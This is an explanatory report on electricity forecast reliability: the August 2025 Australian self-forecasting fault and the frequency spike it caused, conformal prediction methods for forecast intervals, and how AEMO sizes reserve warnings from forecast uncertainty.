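The gap may not matter much in practice. In WattClarity's *Delving deeper into dispatch availability self-forecasting performance*, analyst Linton Corbet rebuilt the weekly test and compared its results with AEMO's decisions. Removing the 60% minimum added only one or two suppressions in most weeks.

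As a faster safeguard, AEMO's control-room staff also watch for gross errors and can suppress a self-forecast by hand. They may wait up to two dispatch intervals first, or act sooner if the grid is at risk. A forecast they suppress stays out of use until the following Tuesday at the earliest, whereas a farm that withdraws its own forecast can bring it back at any time. AEMO designed this difference to encourage farms to act first.

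### The half hour on 19 August

Australia's grid runs at 50 hertz (Hz, cycles per second), and the upper limit of its normal range is 50.15 Hz. When supply exceeds demand, generators speed up and the frequency rises. The table mostly follows WattClarity's *High level view of some contributing factors to 19 August frequency spike* (2025), but the fault's start and end times come from AEMO's notice.

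| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 11:44 | Frequency is 50.027 Hz |
| 11:45 | AEMO's dispatch starts using zero forecasts for the 34 units |
| 11:52:44 | Frequency goes above 50.15 Hz |
| 12:05:28 | Frequency peaks at 50.209 Hz |
| About 12:10 | AEMO raises the reserve for lowering output from 210 to 400 MW |
| 12:11:08 | Frequency returns to the normal band |
| 12:15 | The fault ends |

Within two dispatch intervals, the solar forecast for the mainland fell from 5,167 to 3,406 MW and the wind forecast from 2,368 to 2,266 MW. Together they fell by about 1,860 MW, a quarter of the wind and solar power AEMO was expecting.

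Estimates of the surplus are slightly lower. AEMO's notice gives 1,550 MW, and its quarterly report, quoted in WattClarity's *AEMO frequency monitoring report provides some details of frequency event* (2025), gives about 1,700 MW at one point. Some of the affected farms probably reduced their output to meet the false targets, which would explain part of the difference.

The normal 210 MW of reserve for lowering output was far too small for this surplus, and other generators made up much of the difference. WattClarity's *Three broader questions (re)triggered by the Frequency Spike* (2025) compares generators' output with their targets, using readings taken every four seconds. As the wind and solar farms produced about 1,500 MW too much, the coal, gas and hydro stations and batteries together fell below their targets by nearly the same amount.

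The forecast vendor found the fault and withdrew all its forecasts. AEMO's system automatically switched to AEMO's own forecasts. The forecast totals were back to normal for the dispatch interval that began at 12:10, and the frequency returned to its band about a minute later. AEMO measured the excursion at 1,139 seconds, or about 19 minutes. WattClarity gives about 25 minutes, but its own four-second readings support the shorter figure.

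The fallback worked as soon as it was used, and the delay was in deciding to use it. The forecast totals stayed low for four intervals, twice as long as the control room's guideline allows, and the vendor, rather than the control room, ended the problem. The control room may have hesitated because any suppression it applies lasts until the next Tuesday. The fault happened on a Tuesday, after that week's assessment period had closed, so the farms could have lost their own forecasts for a full week.

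### Why the weekly test had no chance

The weekly period ends at midnight on Monday, so the test doesn't include a fault at 11:45 on Tuesday until six and a half days later. Even then, the test might not have suppressed the forecasts.

Take a solar farm that is producing 80 MW when its forecast drops to zero for six intervals. Suppose that its forecast normally has an MAE of 1.5 MW and an RMSE of 3 MW, against 2 and 4 MW for AEMO's forecast. AEMO leaves out the night, which gives 204 intervals a day for a solar farm. If all of them are assessable, the results are:

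| Period | Intervals | MAE (limit 2.00) | RMSE (limit 4.00) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 week | 1,428 | 1.83 | 5.99 | Fail |
| 4 weeks | 5,712 | 1.58 | 3.96 | Pass |
| 8 weeks | 11,424 | 1.54 | 3.52 | Pass |

The farm fails the test over one week because RMSE is sensitive to a few huge errors, but it only has to pass once, so its forecast stays in use. This is reasonable because the test is meant to find the forecast that is more accurate on average, and half an hour of zeros doesn't change which one that is if the farm's forecasts are better the rest of the time.

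The long record is also weak evidence about new software. AEMO approves a farm's overall forecast and, as it explained in the draft decision *Semi-Scheduled Generation Dispatch Self-Forecast* (2018), treats each forecast as a "black box". It expects farms to test new forecasting models before using them, but when a vendor updates its software, the farm keeps the approval it earned with the old version. In this case the forecasting software changed while the process behind the data did not, and eight weeks of good results with the previous version could not have revealed a fault in the new one.

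### Checks that could have acted in time

AEMO considered faster checks before self-forecasting began. *Market Participant Self-Forecasting Technologies Workshop outcomes and summary*, published by Australia's renewable energy agency, ARENA, describes AEMO's plans after a February 2018 workshop. AEMO had decided against a frozen-value check, but it intended to compare each forecast's recent average error with a threshold and report the average over the latest 15 minutes.

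Later that year Infigen, a wind-farm owner, proposed a system that would compare the self-forecast with AEMO's over the previous 60 minutes and automatically use the more accurate one. To prevent constant switching, it would change forecasts only when the other one was better by a set margin. AEMO objected in its November draft that the forecasts would still switch too often. In its final decision that December, also titled *Semi-Scheduled Generation Dispatch Self-Forecast* (2018), AEMO deferred to a future review both this proposal and a short-term check to help the control room find gross errors.

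Neither the 2023 procedure nor the 2023 FAQ mentions an automatic check of recent errors or a frozen-value check. It is unclear whether AEMO ever added either check. But if an automatic error check had been able to suppress the zeros, they probably would not have remained in dispatch for four intervals.

AEMO's concern about constant switching is a good reason not to pick the slightly better forecast every hour, but a much weaker reason not to check for gross errors. In the solar example, a single error of 80 MW raises the farm's 60-minute MAE from 1.5 to 8 MW, four times AEMO's figure. Even a rule that required the self-forecast's error to be three times AEMO's would have triggered a switch after the first bad outcome.

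The next table compares the options, with illustrative thresholds.

| Check | Earliest action on 19 August | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Range, from zero to registered capacity | Never, because zero is allowed | Accepts any plausible wrong value |
| Frozen value, the same number three times in a row | Third faulty forecast | Solar farms correctly repeat zero all night |
| Rolling error over 60 minutes | Second or third faulty forecast | Needs at least one bad outcome first |
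| Sudden zero, while the farm is producing more than 10% of capacity | First faulty forecast | Also rejects true warnings of a shutdown |
| Several sudden zeros from one vendor | First faulty forecast | Needs an accurate list of each vendor's farms |

A frozen-value check would have helped little, because the first and third forecasts are ten minutes apart and the frequency left its band less than eight minutes after the fault began. AEMO's decision to leave out that check was therefore probably not the main weakness. A sudden-zero check would have worked before any bad forecast reached dispatch, because it needed only the farm's current output and AEMO's own forecast for the same interval, and AEMO had both.

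A sudden-zero check could flag correct forecasts, because turbines shut down in very high winds and a farm may know that it is about to disconnect for repairs. If AEMO rejected such a forecast, it would count on power that was about to disappear. For a single farm, wrongly accepting or rejecting a zero would have little effect. The surplus on 19 August averaged about 46 MW per unit, and the usual reserve could have absorbed more than four times that amount. It may be best to accept a single zero and react only when several arrive together.

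Coincidences of that kind should be very rare. Suppose each of the 34 units really drops to zero without warning in one interval out of 10,000, or about ten times a year. If these drops were independent, three or more units would drop in the same interval about once in 1,600 years. They aren't fully independent, because a storm or a network fault can shut down several neighbouring farms at once. A check could allow for this by requiring the units to be far apart, as they were on 19 August, when the faulty zeros came from farms across the market.

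AEMO could also compare the farms' total forecast with its own total for the same farms. If the typical gap between the two forecasts for one farm is 5 MW, the typical gap for 34 farms combined is about 29 MW if the gaps are unrelated (5 × √34) and 170 MW if they all move together. Either way, an alarm set at 500 MW would seldom go off by accident. The gap on 19 August was more than three times that threshold.

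### Thirty-four units and one vendor

Under its procedure, AEMO treats each farm separately and deals only with the farm's owner, who is responsible for managing any vendors. After the weekly test, 34 units with good results look like 34 separate successes, although they all depended on the same company's software.

AEMO has the information to group farms by forecast provider. Farms name their provider when they register, each provider gets its own security certificate, and AEMO assigns a model number that farms are supposed to include with every forecast. AEMO doesn't check that number when a forecast arrives, so a monitor that relied on it would need to add that check.

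Using more vendors would make faults smaller but more frequent. If each of the 34 units had its own vendor, and every vendor released one bad update every five years, there would be about seven incidents a year, with an average surplus of 46 MW. If all the units shared one vendor, there would be one incident every five years, with a surplus of about 1,550 MW. The surplus would add up to the same amount over time, but the normal 210 MW of reserve would cover each of the small incidents and not the large one.

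This assumes that small vendors are as careful as a large one, which may not be true. A large vendor can afford better testing, and its forecasts may be more accurate on ordinary days. It could also get most of the benefit of diversity by releasing updates in stages. An update sent to three average units first would have put about 140 MW at risk, which is within the usual reserve.

### What AEMO did afterwards

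AEMO switched the affected sites to its own forecasts and kept the sites' self-forecasts suppressed until it was satisfied that the extra risk had passed. The vendor immediately changed how it releases software. AEMO also began to examine how well generators had responded to the rise in frequency. It later published a separate incident report, *Self-forecasting errors and frequency excursion on 19 August 2025*.

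AEMO classed the event as a system-level failure, different from the sudden loss of a power station or line, and noted that no explicit frequency standard covers such failures. It has proposed that the Reliability Panel, which sets these standards, consider creating one.

AEMO also declared a scheduling error, which may allow affected companies to claim compensation. McArdle dates the declaration to 27 November 2025, though another page on the same site gives 27 October. Generators that cut output to bring the frequency down could have a claim, since they gave up sales at prices McArdle describes as attractive.

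## When can a stated confidence level be believed?

A 90% prediction interval uses only past data to predict the size of future errors. How far to believe it depends on how the system sets the interval's width and on whether future errors will resemble past ones. Some methods can keep the long-run miss rate close to 10% under almost any change, but this is of limited use to an operator or trader, who has to act on the next interval even though it may still be far too narrow.

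### How a system gets an interval

One way is *quantile regression*, which trains a model to forecast a quantile directly. O'Connor, Bahloul and colleagues (2025), in *The Evolution of Probabilistic Price Forecasting Techniques*, explain how two quantiles form an interval. The 5% and 95% quantiles, for example, are the ends of a 90% interval. Training uses a lopsided penalty. For the 95% quantile of a price, the penalty is 9.5 for an outcome £10 above the forecast and only 0.5 for one £10 below it. The total penalty is smallest when about 5% of the training outcomes lie above the forecast, by the same reasoning that led to the 99% quantile in the reserve example.

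Another way to estimate uncertainty is to use an *ensemble*, a set of forecasts from different models, or from one weather model run from slightly different starting conditions. With 100 forecasts of tomorrow's demand, the range from the 5th smallest to the 95th smallest can serve as a rough 90% interval. However, models that share data and assumptions tend to make the same mistakes, so their agreement is weak evidence that they are right.

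Neither method guarantees its coverage. *Conformal prediction* does, under an assumption discussed below. It works with any forecasting model and sets the width from that model's past errors. Stocker, Małgorzewicz and colleagues (2025), in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Time Series Forecasting*, give the steps of the simplest version, split conformal prediction:

1. Divide the past data in two. Train the model on one part and hold back the other.
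2. Forecast each held-back outcome and record the size of the error.
3. Sort the n errors and take the one at rank 0.9 × (n + 1), rounded up.
4. Add that error to each new forecast, and subtract it, to get the ends of a 90% interval.

With 99 held-back errors, the rank is 0.9 × 100 = 90. If the 90th smallest error is 820 MW and the new forecast is 30,000 MW, the interval runs from 29,180 to 30,820 MW. If nothing distinguishes the new forecast's error from the 99 old ones, it is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100 when all 100 are sorted by size. It therefore has a 90% chance of being among the 90 smallest, which would put the actual value inside the interval. This holds for any error distribution and any model, though a bad model will have wide intervals.

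With fewer than nine errors, the required rank is higher than the number of errors, so only an unlimited interval keeps the 90% guarantee. The 90% is also an average over all the sets of errors the forecaster might have held back. For a particular set of 99 errors, the true coverage typically differs from 90% by two or three percentage points.

### The assumption behind the guarantee

The counting argument requires the errors to be *exchangeable*, meaning every ordering of them is equally likely. Data recorded over time rarely satisfies this. Stocker and colleagues give the example of a website that sets its intervals using data from January to November, then appears in a viral video on 1 December and triples its traffic, so the earlier errors are no longer a guide to the new ones. Share returns can cause a similar problem without any permanent change, because volatile days cluster. An interval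 based on a quiet period will be too narrow when a volatile one begins.

Stocker and colleagues show that if errors depend on one another but the dependence fades quickly, and the process itself stays the same, split conformal prediction falls only slightly short of its stated coverage. Distribution shift is the most serious violation. They group the remedies into four families: giving recent errors more weight, dropping old errors, treating whole blocks of data rather than single observations as exchangeable, and adjusting the target after each outcome. If the weighting shrinks each error's weight by 1% a day, an error from 69 days ago counts about half as much as today's.

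The guarantee also covers only the average over all conditions. Suppose an interval has the same width every day and contains 97% of outcomes on the 90 calm days in a season but only 27% on the 10 stormy ones. Its overall coverage is 0.9 × 97% + 0.1 × 27% = 90%, as stated, but it fails on most of the stormy days, when the operator needs it.

### Correcting the width after every outcome

Adaptive conformal inference (ACI), which Gibbs and Candès introduced in 2021, widens the interval after each miss and narrows it after each hit. Their version adjusts the quantile level. Li (2026), in *Announced Breaks Separate Conformal Reliability from Frequency Calibration*, applies the same rule to the half-width, the distance from the forecast to either end of the interval:

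next half-width = current half-width + γ × (miss − α)

Here "miss" is 1 after a miss and 0 after a hit, α is the target miss rate, and γ is the step size. With α = 0.1 and γ = 50 MW, a miss adds 45 MW and a hit removes 5 MW. These changes cancel out when one outcome in ten is a miss.

This can be slow. Suppose the errors double in size, so that a half-width of 1,163 MW should become 2,326 MW. At 45 MW per miss, that takes at least 26 forecasts, even if every one is a miss. If the errors follow a normal distribution, only about 41% of outcomes miss at first, and the half-width takes about 60 forecasts to get halfway. A step size of 500 MW could double the half-width in three misses, but it would also remove 1,000 MW after 20 hits, so the interval would keep swinging between too wide and too narrow.

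The long-run guarantee follows from adding up the changes. Over any period,

final half-width − initial half-width = γ × (misses − α × forecasts)

If the half-width rises from 1,163 to 2,163 MW over 1,000 forecasts, there were 20 more misses than the planned 100 (1,000 MW divided by 50 MW per extra miss), a miss rate of 12%. The same rise over 10,000 forecasts would mean a miss rate of 10.2%. If the errors are bounded, the half-width is too, so the miss rate must approach 10% as the number of forecasts grows. This requires no assumption about exchangeability or how the data changes.

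But the same equation holds for useless intervals. An interval that is infinitely wide on nine days out of ten and has zero width on the tenth also misses 10% of the time. Li therefore distinguishes an auditor reviewing a finished quarter, who wants its miss rate to be near 10%, from a dispatcher or risk manager, who needs the next interval to have a 90% chance of containing the outcome. In one of Li's simulations, the true coverage of ACI's next interval was still 7.8 percentage points away from 90% on average after 5,000 forecasts, even though the process had not changed again in that time. The half-width kept moving up and down around the right value because the step size never shrank.

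### When the date of a change is known

Market operators announce many changes in advance. On 1 October 2021, Australia's electricity market began settling payments on five-minute prices instead of half-hour averages. Li trained a simple forecaster of the daily price in New South Wales, used its errors from before the switch to set a 90% interval, and left both unchanged afterward. The interval contained the price on only 206 of the next 400 days, or 51.5%.

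Li studied two ways to use such a date. The *restarted quantile* sets the half-width to the 90% quantile of only the errors since the change. *Restarted ACI* sets it to the 90% quantile of all errors so far, then adjusts it in larger steps than usual for a while.

The restarted quantile is better for the next interval. Li proves that, for independent errors, the gap between its coverage and 90% shrinks at a rate of 1/√n, where n is the number of errors since the change. No method has a better rate in the worst case, even one that is given the date of the change. The gap comes from the same sampling variation that affects ordinary conformal intervals. The true coverage of a quantile estimated from n errors has a standard deviation of about √(0.9 × 0.1 / n), so its average distance from 90% is roughly 0.24/√n, or 3.4 percentage points after 50 errors and 1.7 after 200.

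Restarted ACI is better than the restarted quantile for the finished period. If the errors have an upper limit and Li's minimum interval width rarely applies, restarted ACI's miss rate approaches 10% at a rate of 1/n, where n is the number of forecasts. Halving the gap takes twice as many forecasts, compared with four times as many for the restarted quantile's coverage. Li simulated 1,000 series for each kind of change. The results below are in percentage points.

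| Distance from target | Restarted quantile | Restarted ACI | Ordinary ACI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage of the 50th interval, after a shift of 5 standard deviations | 3.5 | 6.5 | 8.1 |
| Miss rate over the first 50 forecasts, after a shift of 2 standard deviations | 4.9 | 0.8 | 3.2 |

Of five methods that did not use the date, the best combined several versions of ACI with different step sizes and was 5.2 points away on the 50th interval.

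Restarting makes the intervals less reliable if nothing has changed. In simulations without a shift, the restarted quantile was 3.6 points from the target at the 50th forecast, while the best version of ACI was 1.7 points away. The effect was larger when Li forecast daily changes in the ten-year Treasury yield and restarted at each of 38 interest-rate decisions by the US Federal Reserve. The decisions were about 31 trading days apart, so the record after each restart stayed short. The restarted quantile's intervals covered 86.2% of outcomes, compared with 90.0% for ordinary ACI.

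### Nine real changes

Li also collected nine announced changes, taking each date from an official document before looking at any prices. The table shows how far the 90% quantile of the forecast errors shifted after each change, in standard deviations of the errors before the change. A negative shift means the errors became smaller.

| Change | Shift in the error quantile | Later coverage of an interval fixed at the change |
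|---|---|---|
| Texas reserve curve, March 2019 | −0.13 | 90.0% |
| Texas reserve curve, March 2020 | −0.01 | 89.3% |
| Australian five-minute settlement, October 2021 | 2.52 | 51.5% |
| Texas offer cap, January 2022 | −0.09 | 88.5% |
| US Federal Reserve decision, March 2022 | 0.60 | 66.0% |
| PJM reserve pricing, October 2022 | −1.29 | 98.0% |
| Australian administered price cap, December 2022 | −1.67 | 99.0% |
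| Australian market price cap, July 2025 | 0.02 | 89.5% |
| Texas real-time market redesign, December 2025 | 0.46 | 76.9% |

In the simulations, restarting ACI did not help for shifts up to 1.06 but clearly helped for shifts of 1.89 or more. Only the Australian change of 2021, a shift of 2.52, was that large. Based on the simulations, a restart after that change would bring the miss rate 2.0 percentage points closer to target, and the Australian record was long enough to detect a difference of 1.0 point. For the other eight changes, any gain would have been too small to detect.

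This "detectable gain" is therefore a prediction from simulations, and it did not appear in the actual Australian prices. The combination of ACI versions, which did not use the date, had the miss rate closest to 10%. No method gave a reliable next interval. At the 50th forecast after the change, even the best half-width covered only about 45% of later errors.

The likely reason is that the process kept changing. The 400 days included the energy crisis of 2022, when fuel costs drove up Australian power prices and AEMO suspended the market in June. Li did not test whether the errors stayed stable after the switch, and the forecaster was trained on only 50 days of prices in 2020. Much of the drop to 51.5% may have had little to do with five-minute settlement. The drop still shows how badly a fixed interval can fail, but it is weak evidence about the effect of an announced rule change.

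### Recomputing old errors

Old errors are also a poor guide to a model's present accuracy if an operator has retrained it since a shift, because an older version made them. Jun and Ohn (2026), in *Online Conformal Inference with Retrospective Adjustment for Faster Adaptation to Distribution Shift*, therefore refit the model after every outcome and recompute all the past errors, about 250 in this case, as if the current model had made those forecasts.

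A model looks too accurate on data that it has already seen, so each error has to come from a model fitted without that observation. This would normally require about 250 extra fits per update. Jun and Ohn avoid them by using kernel ridge regression, a method of fitting smooth curves that has an exact shortcut:

error without the observation = error with it / (1 − S)

S measures how strongly an observation pulls the fitted curve towards itself. If the ordinary error at an observation is 60 and S is 0.25, the error when the curve is fitted without that observation is 60 / (1 − 0.25) = 80. On electricity data, the method took 1.4 milliseconds per update, compared with 2.9 seconds for repeated fitting.

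The first tests used simulated series of 1,000 observations in which the relation between inputs and outcome changed after the 250th. Each simulation was repeated 50 times, and the intervals were meant to cover 90% of outcomes. With ordinary ACI and the same type of model, the intervals covered 95.5% of outcomes and had an average width of 4.13. With recomputed errors, they covered 90.5% and had an average width of 2.89, which is 30% narrower. In a simulation with a curved relation, recomputing the errors reduced coverage from 93.7% to 90.3% and made the intervals 19% narrower. The ordinary intervals were probably too wide because the large errors from just after the shift stayed in the record.

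Jun and Ohn then used two series of real prices, forecasting each price from the previous ten. One was Australian electricity prices, and the other was the share price of the insurer AIG, with 3,000 observations before and 3,000 after 15 September 2008. AIG's share price collapsed in the financial crisis and afterwards moved on a much smaller scale. On both series, the coverage of the comparison methods dropped sharply when prices changed and then recovered gradually, while their intervals widened. With recomputed errors, coverage stayed nearly constant with almost no extra width.

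These results are encouraging, but they average coverage over 250 observations at a time. Ten misses in a row would lower that average by less than 4 percentage points, and a trader could lose a lot of money in ten days. Forecasting the level of a share price is also much easier than forecasting its return, which determines a trader's profit. The shortcut works only for certain kinds of model, and the update time rises to 27 milliseconds with a window of 1,000 observations.

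### Extreme prices in Great Britain

A forecast interval can contain the actual value as often as stated over a whole year and still miss it in nearly every hour that matters. Agrawal and O'Sullivan (2026) tested this on Great Britain's day-ahead electricity auction in *Tail reliability in probabilistic electricity price forecasts*. Each model forecast the next day's hourly prices using only information available at 09:20, before the auction closed. The test covered all 8,759 hourly prices of 2025, of which 52 were above £200 per megawatt-hour (MWh).

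The researchers compared a neural network with a *quantile regression forest*, a collection of decision trees that builds its quantiles from past prices in similar conditions. They then tried two ways to improve the network's intervals. One was conformal correction, using errors from the latest 60 days. The other was *quantile regression averaging*, which combined the quantiles of the network, the forest and a standard price-forecasting model, with weights based on their past performance.

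| Method, 90% interval | Coverage, all hours | Average width, £/MWh | Coverage above £200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network | 89.5% | 32.5 | 12% |
| Network with conformal correction | 90.0% | 34.1 | 19% |
| Quantile forest | 91.7% | 36.6 | 71% |
| Standard model | 89.3% | 37.4 | 6% |
| Combination of all three models | 90.0% | 32.8 | 65% |

The conformal correction fixed the small shortfall in average coverage, but its intervals contained only 10 of the 52 extreme prices, up from 6. It adds the same amount to the upper end of the interval at every hour, so it can't widen the interval more for a likely price spike than for a quiet night. Combining the network with the forest produced intervals that contained 34 of the 52 and were only 1% wider than the network's own. The combination gave the network more weight in the middle of the distribution and the forest more weight at the extremes.

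Coverage above £200 can make a well-calibrated forecast look poor, because it selects hours by their outcome. In a year, about 438 hourly prices would fall above the upper end of a perfectly calibrated 90% interval, and the highest prices are the most likely to be among them. Missing all 52 hours above £200 would lower the year's coverage by only 0.6 percentage points. Agrawal and O'Sullivan set the threshold before looking at the test year, and the combination also did better on scores that include every hour, so the improvement is probably real. But 52 hours is a small sample, and many of them came in clusters.

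The forest can't forecast a price higher than any in its training data, which covered the latest 364 days. At the start of 2025, its upper quantiles could not exceed £430, the highest price of 2024, but the price reached £620 later in 2025. Its good results therefore depended on spikes resembling earlier ones.

Conformal correction sometimes works better than combining models. Agrawal and O'Sullivan cite a study of the Nordic market by Kath and Ziel in which conformal 90% intervals covered between 89.5% and 90.3% of outcomes, while those from quantile regression averaging covered only 80.9%. A conformal correction is useful when the average coverage is wrong, while combining models is useful when one model captures something another misses.

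### Are general-purpose forecasting models calibrated?

Since about 2023, researchers have trained large models on many unrelated time series, so that users can forecast a new series without further training. These general-purpose models usually supply their own intervals, which are fairly good on average. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Adler, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested five of the models and found them better calibrated than two strong conventional models. The five also showed no general tendency to be overconfident, a common fault in other neural networks.

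Heurich, Granz and Landgraf (2026), in *RareCP*, report coverage for six models forecasting one step ahead on 22 datasets, including energy and finance data. The stated coverage was 80%. Average actual coverage was 83% for TimesFM-2.5, 80% for TiRex, 78% for Moirai-2, 76% for Chronos-2 and TabPFN-TS, and 75% for Toto. Coverage of 75% means a quarter more misses than stated. That would matter for a reserve calculation, but it is a much smaller failure than the Australian one.

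A model's stated confidence can become less reliable the further ahead it forecasts. *Evaluating Accuracy and Probabilistic Reliability of Zero-Shot Time Series Foundation Models* (Michael, Symeonides and Trihinas, 2026) compares six models on energy, traffic and financial data. Models that process a series in blocks, a common design, forecast accurately but had calibration problems at long horizons. Models based on xLSTM, a type of recurrent network, stayed well calibrated at all the horizons tested.

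*Evaluating Uncertainty Calibration in Probabilistic Time Series Foundation Models* (2026) warns that whether a model seems well calibrated can depend on how it expresses its forecast, how far ahead it forecasts and how researchers average the results. For example, if a model's 80% intervals cover 95% of outcomes one hour ahead and 65% a day ahead, their average coverage is 80%, which hides the error at both horizons. An operator who schedules power stations a day ahead should therefore check day-ahead coverage on their own data.

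### When the forecast and its confidence fail together

All these methods derive the confidence signal from the same data as the forecast, which is a serious weakness. If the data stops being representative, both can fail at once, leaving the interval narrow when it should widen. The British neural network, for example, was trained on few prices above £200, so it neither forecast them nor allowed for them.

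Held-back errors partly solve this problem. They come from data the model did not learn from, so they reveal when it has fitted its training data too closely. Holding data back leaves less for training, but *Foundation models for time series forecasting* (2025) points out that a general-purpose model needs no training on the user's series, which frees most of the data for setting the interval's width. Held-back errors still come from the past, however, and the interval that covered 51.5% of outcomes in Australia relied on such errors.

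Some newer methods give up part of that separation to get narrower intervals. Heurich and colleagues use the same past errors to learn which past situations resemble the present and to set the interval width. They acknowledge that this breaks a condition of their theory, but they chose it because small datasets leave too few errors to split. On the ten datasets used to tune the method, coverage was 79–80% against a target of 80%. On the full set of 22, it fell to 72–75%. Reusing the errors may explain part of the shortfall, but the full set also had more varied data, and the researchers did not retune the method for it.

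ACI comes closest to answering the objection because it uses new outcomes to set the width of its intervals. When Heurich and colleagues applied it to four forecasting models on the 22 datasets, average coverage rose from 77% to between 79% and 80%, and the intervals became 8–11% wider. The table compares what each approach protects against and what its drawbacks are.

| How the system sets the width | Failure it protects against | Cost in width |
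|---|---|---|
| Model's own quantiles | None | None |
| Held-back past errors, updated daily | Overconfidence from fitting the training data too closely | 5% in the British test |
| ACI | A lasting shift, after enough new outcomes | 8–11% on the 22 datasets |
| Restarted quantile | A shift on a known date | Two unlimited intervals after each restart, then unstable widths |
| Combination of different models | A blind spot in one of them | 1% in the British test |

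The downside of combining models may not be small in other markets, since keeping it small depends on finding models that fail in different conditions. A shift that affects all the models, such as a price higher than any on record, can still make the combined forecast fail.

None of these methods can widen the interval before the first surprise. ACI and the restarted quantile need outcomes from after the shift, as do the betting tests that can reveal a false coverage claim, so late outcomes delay the correction as much as they delay an alarm. ACI and the restarted quantile also need accurate outcome readings. If a meter freezes at a value close to the forecasts, every outcome appears to fall inside the interval, and with a step size of 50 MW the half-width shrinks by 5 MW each time.

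## How do grid operators turn doubt about a forecast into reserve?

A grid operator needs more reserve when its forecasts are less certain, and that uncertainty changes from hour to hour. A mild night is much easier to forecast than a hot afternoon with scattered cloud. For each region of its main grid, AEMO expresses this uncertainty in megawatts as the *forecast uncertainty measure* (FUM). The error in AEMO's forecast of spare supply should stay below the FUM 95% of the time. If the expected reserve is smaller than the FUM, AEMO warns the market that the region may run short.

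### Surplus supply and its error

AEMO's *Reserve Level Declaration Guidelines* (2024) give the formula for the forecast surplus in a mainland region:

surplus = C + I + R − D

C is the available capacity of the power stations and batteries that AEMO can schedule, I is the power that neighbouring regions could send, R is the forecast output of large wind and solar farms, and D is demand. A hypothetical region would have a surplus of 850 MW if it had 9,000 MW of schedulable capacity, 600 MW available from its neighbours, 1,250 MW of forecast wind and solar output, and 10,000 MW of demand.

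The error is the forecast surplus minus the actual surplus. If the region ends up with only 650 MW to spare, the error is +200 MW. Positive errors are the dangerous ones because they mean the region has less to spare than forecast. The error includes the combined effect of heatwaves, cloud, power station faults and congested lines. AEMO therefore doesn't have to assume that demand and wind errors are independent, because past errors in the surplus already reflect any tendency for them to occur together.

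A machine-learning model then estimates the 95% quantile of the error by quantile regression. Its inputs are:

- how far ahead the forecast looks;
- the forecast temperature;
- the forecast strength of sunlight;
- the forecast output of large wind and solar farms;
- the present mix of coal, gas and hydro generation;
- the current error in the demand forecast, for forecasts less than 24 hours ahead;
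- the date and time.

The demand error is the model's only input that measures the forecasts' current accuracy. A run of bad wind forecasts would affect the FUM only after retraining, which AEMO does every three months, typically on five years of data, so one new quarter is a twentieth of the record. Suppose the errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 500 MW, which gives a FUM of 822 MW, and the standard deviation doubles for a whole quarter. If none of the inputs reflects the change, retraining raises the FUM to only about 860 MW, when it should be 1,645 MW.

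The current model dates from June 2024. According to AEMO's *Changes to Reserve Level Declaration Guidelines* (2024), AEMO replaced the previous model mainly to reduce its dependence on the outside company whose software ran it. AEMO also added the date and time as an input, which lowered the average FUM at night relative to the day because there is no uncertainty about solar output at night.

### When AEMO issues a warning

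AEMO compares the expected reserve with the FUM and with the largest credible losses, meaning the worst breakdowns it considers reasonably possible, such as the failure of a big generating unit. It has three levels of lack-of-reserve warning.

| Level | AEMO forecasts the condition if expected reserve is | The condition is actually present if |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | below the two largest losses combined, or below the FUM | losing both, one after the other, would force power cuts |
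| 2 | below the largest loss, or below the FUM | losing the largest would force power cuts |
| 3 | zero or less | AEMO is already cutting off customers for lack of reserve |

The threshold for a forecast at the second level is therefore

threshold = the larger of the largest credible loss and the FUM

Suppose the invented region's largest loss is 700 MW and its FUM is 900 MW. The threshold is 900 MW, so the expected reserve of 850 MW triggers a warning. If the FUM were near zero, the threshold would be 700 MW and there would be no warning.

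The FUM applies only to forecasts. Once the half-hour arrives, AEMO knows the reserve, and only the possible breakdowns matter. A warning can therefore prove false even when the FUM is perfectly calibrated. If the forecast errors are normal and centred on zero, a FUM of 900 MW implies a standard deviation of about 547 MW. The surplus then has about a 6% chance of disappearing entirely, just above the 5% at which the FUM triggers a warning. It has about a 39% chance of falling below 700 MW, which would make the second-level condition real, so about three in five warnings like this one would not come true.

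### What a warning sets in motion

A warning first gives companies a chance to solve the problem themselves, for example by making more generation available. If they don't, a second-level forecast allows AEMO to order generators to run, cancel maintenance on power lines or buy emergency reserve. This reserve comes from outside the normal market, much of it from factories and other customers who agree to use less power.

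AEMO pays for reserve in stages. It can sign short-notice contracts at no cost, then pays to get a provider ready (*pre-activation*) and pays again for the energy the provider delivers or saves (*activation*). AEMO tries to make each decision as late as it safely can.

AEMO's *Reliability and Emergency Reserve Trader (RERT) Quarterly Report Q4 2024* (2025) describes how high temperatures pushed forecast demand in New South Wales above 12,000 MW on 27 November 2024. AEMO forecast a second-level shortage, which did occur. It contracted all 605 MW of short-notice reserve available in the state, about half of it from one aluminium smelter. It pre-activated 184 MW, and the providers delivered 65 megawatt-hours (MWh).

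The reserve cost A$3.55 million, including A$2.55 million for pre-activation. That was A$56,359 per MWh delivered, more than the A$49,380 that AEMO uses as the value to customers of avoiding a lost MWh. AEMO attributed the excess to pre-activating reserve that it didn't end up needing. That doesn't make the decision wrong, since the reserve was also insurance against a larger shortage.

Some of these costs don't depend on warnings. AEMO had also contracted 85 MW in New South Wales for the whole summer, at an average of A$675 per megawatt per day for availability alone. Emergency reserve cost A$23.9 million in the year to June 2025, according to *The National Electricity Market Reliability & Security Report FY2025* (2026), a review by AEMC, the commission that makes the market's rules. The November event, the only activation that year, accounted for about 15% of the cost.

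### Limits on the FUM

A faulty FUM could cause a needless warning or suppress a necessary one. AEMO therefore limits the FUM's size and how much it can change between successive calculations for the same half-hour. The table shows some of the limits, in MW.

| Limit | New South Wales | Queensland | South Australia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum, half an hour ahead | 759 | 747 | 311 |
| Maximum, 6 hours ahead | 1,572 | 1,178 | 524 |
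| Maximum, 24 hours ahead | 2,123 | 1,294 | 701 |
| Largest fall per calculation, up to 6 hours ahead | 142 | 90 | 48 |
| Largest rise per calculation, up to 18 hours ahead | 19 | 12 | 6 |

In the last few hours, the FUM can fall much faster than it can rise, probably because uncertainty normally shrinks as the forecast time approaches. These limits protect well against false alarms. If a software fault made the calculated FUM for New South Wales jump from 600 to 5,000 MW, the limits would hold the next value to 619 MW, and AEMO would have hours to find the fault.

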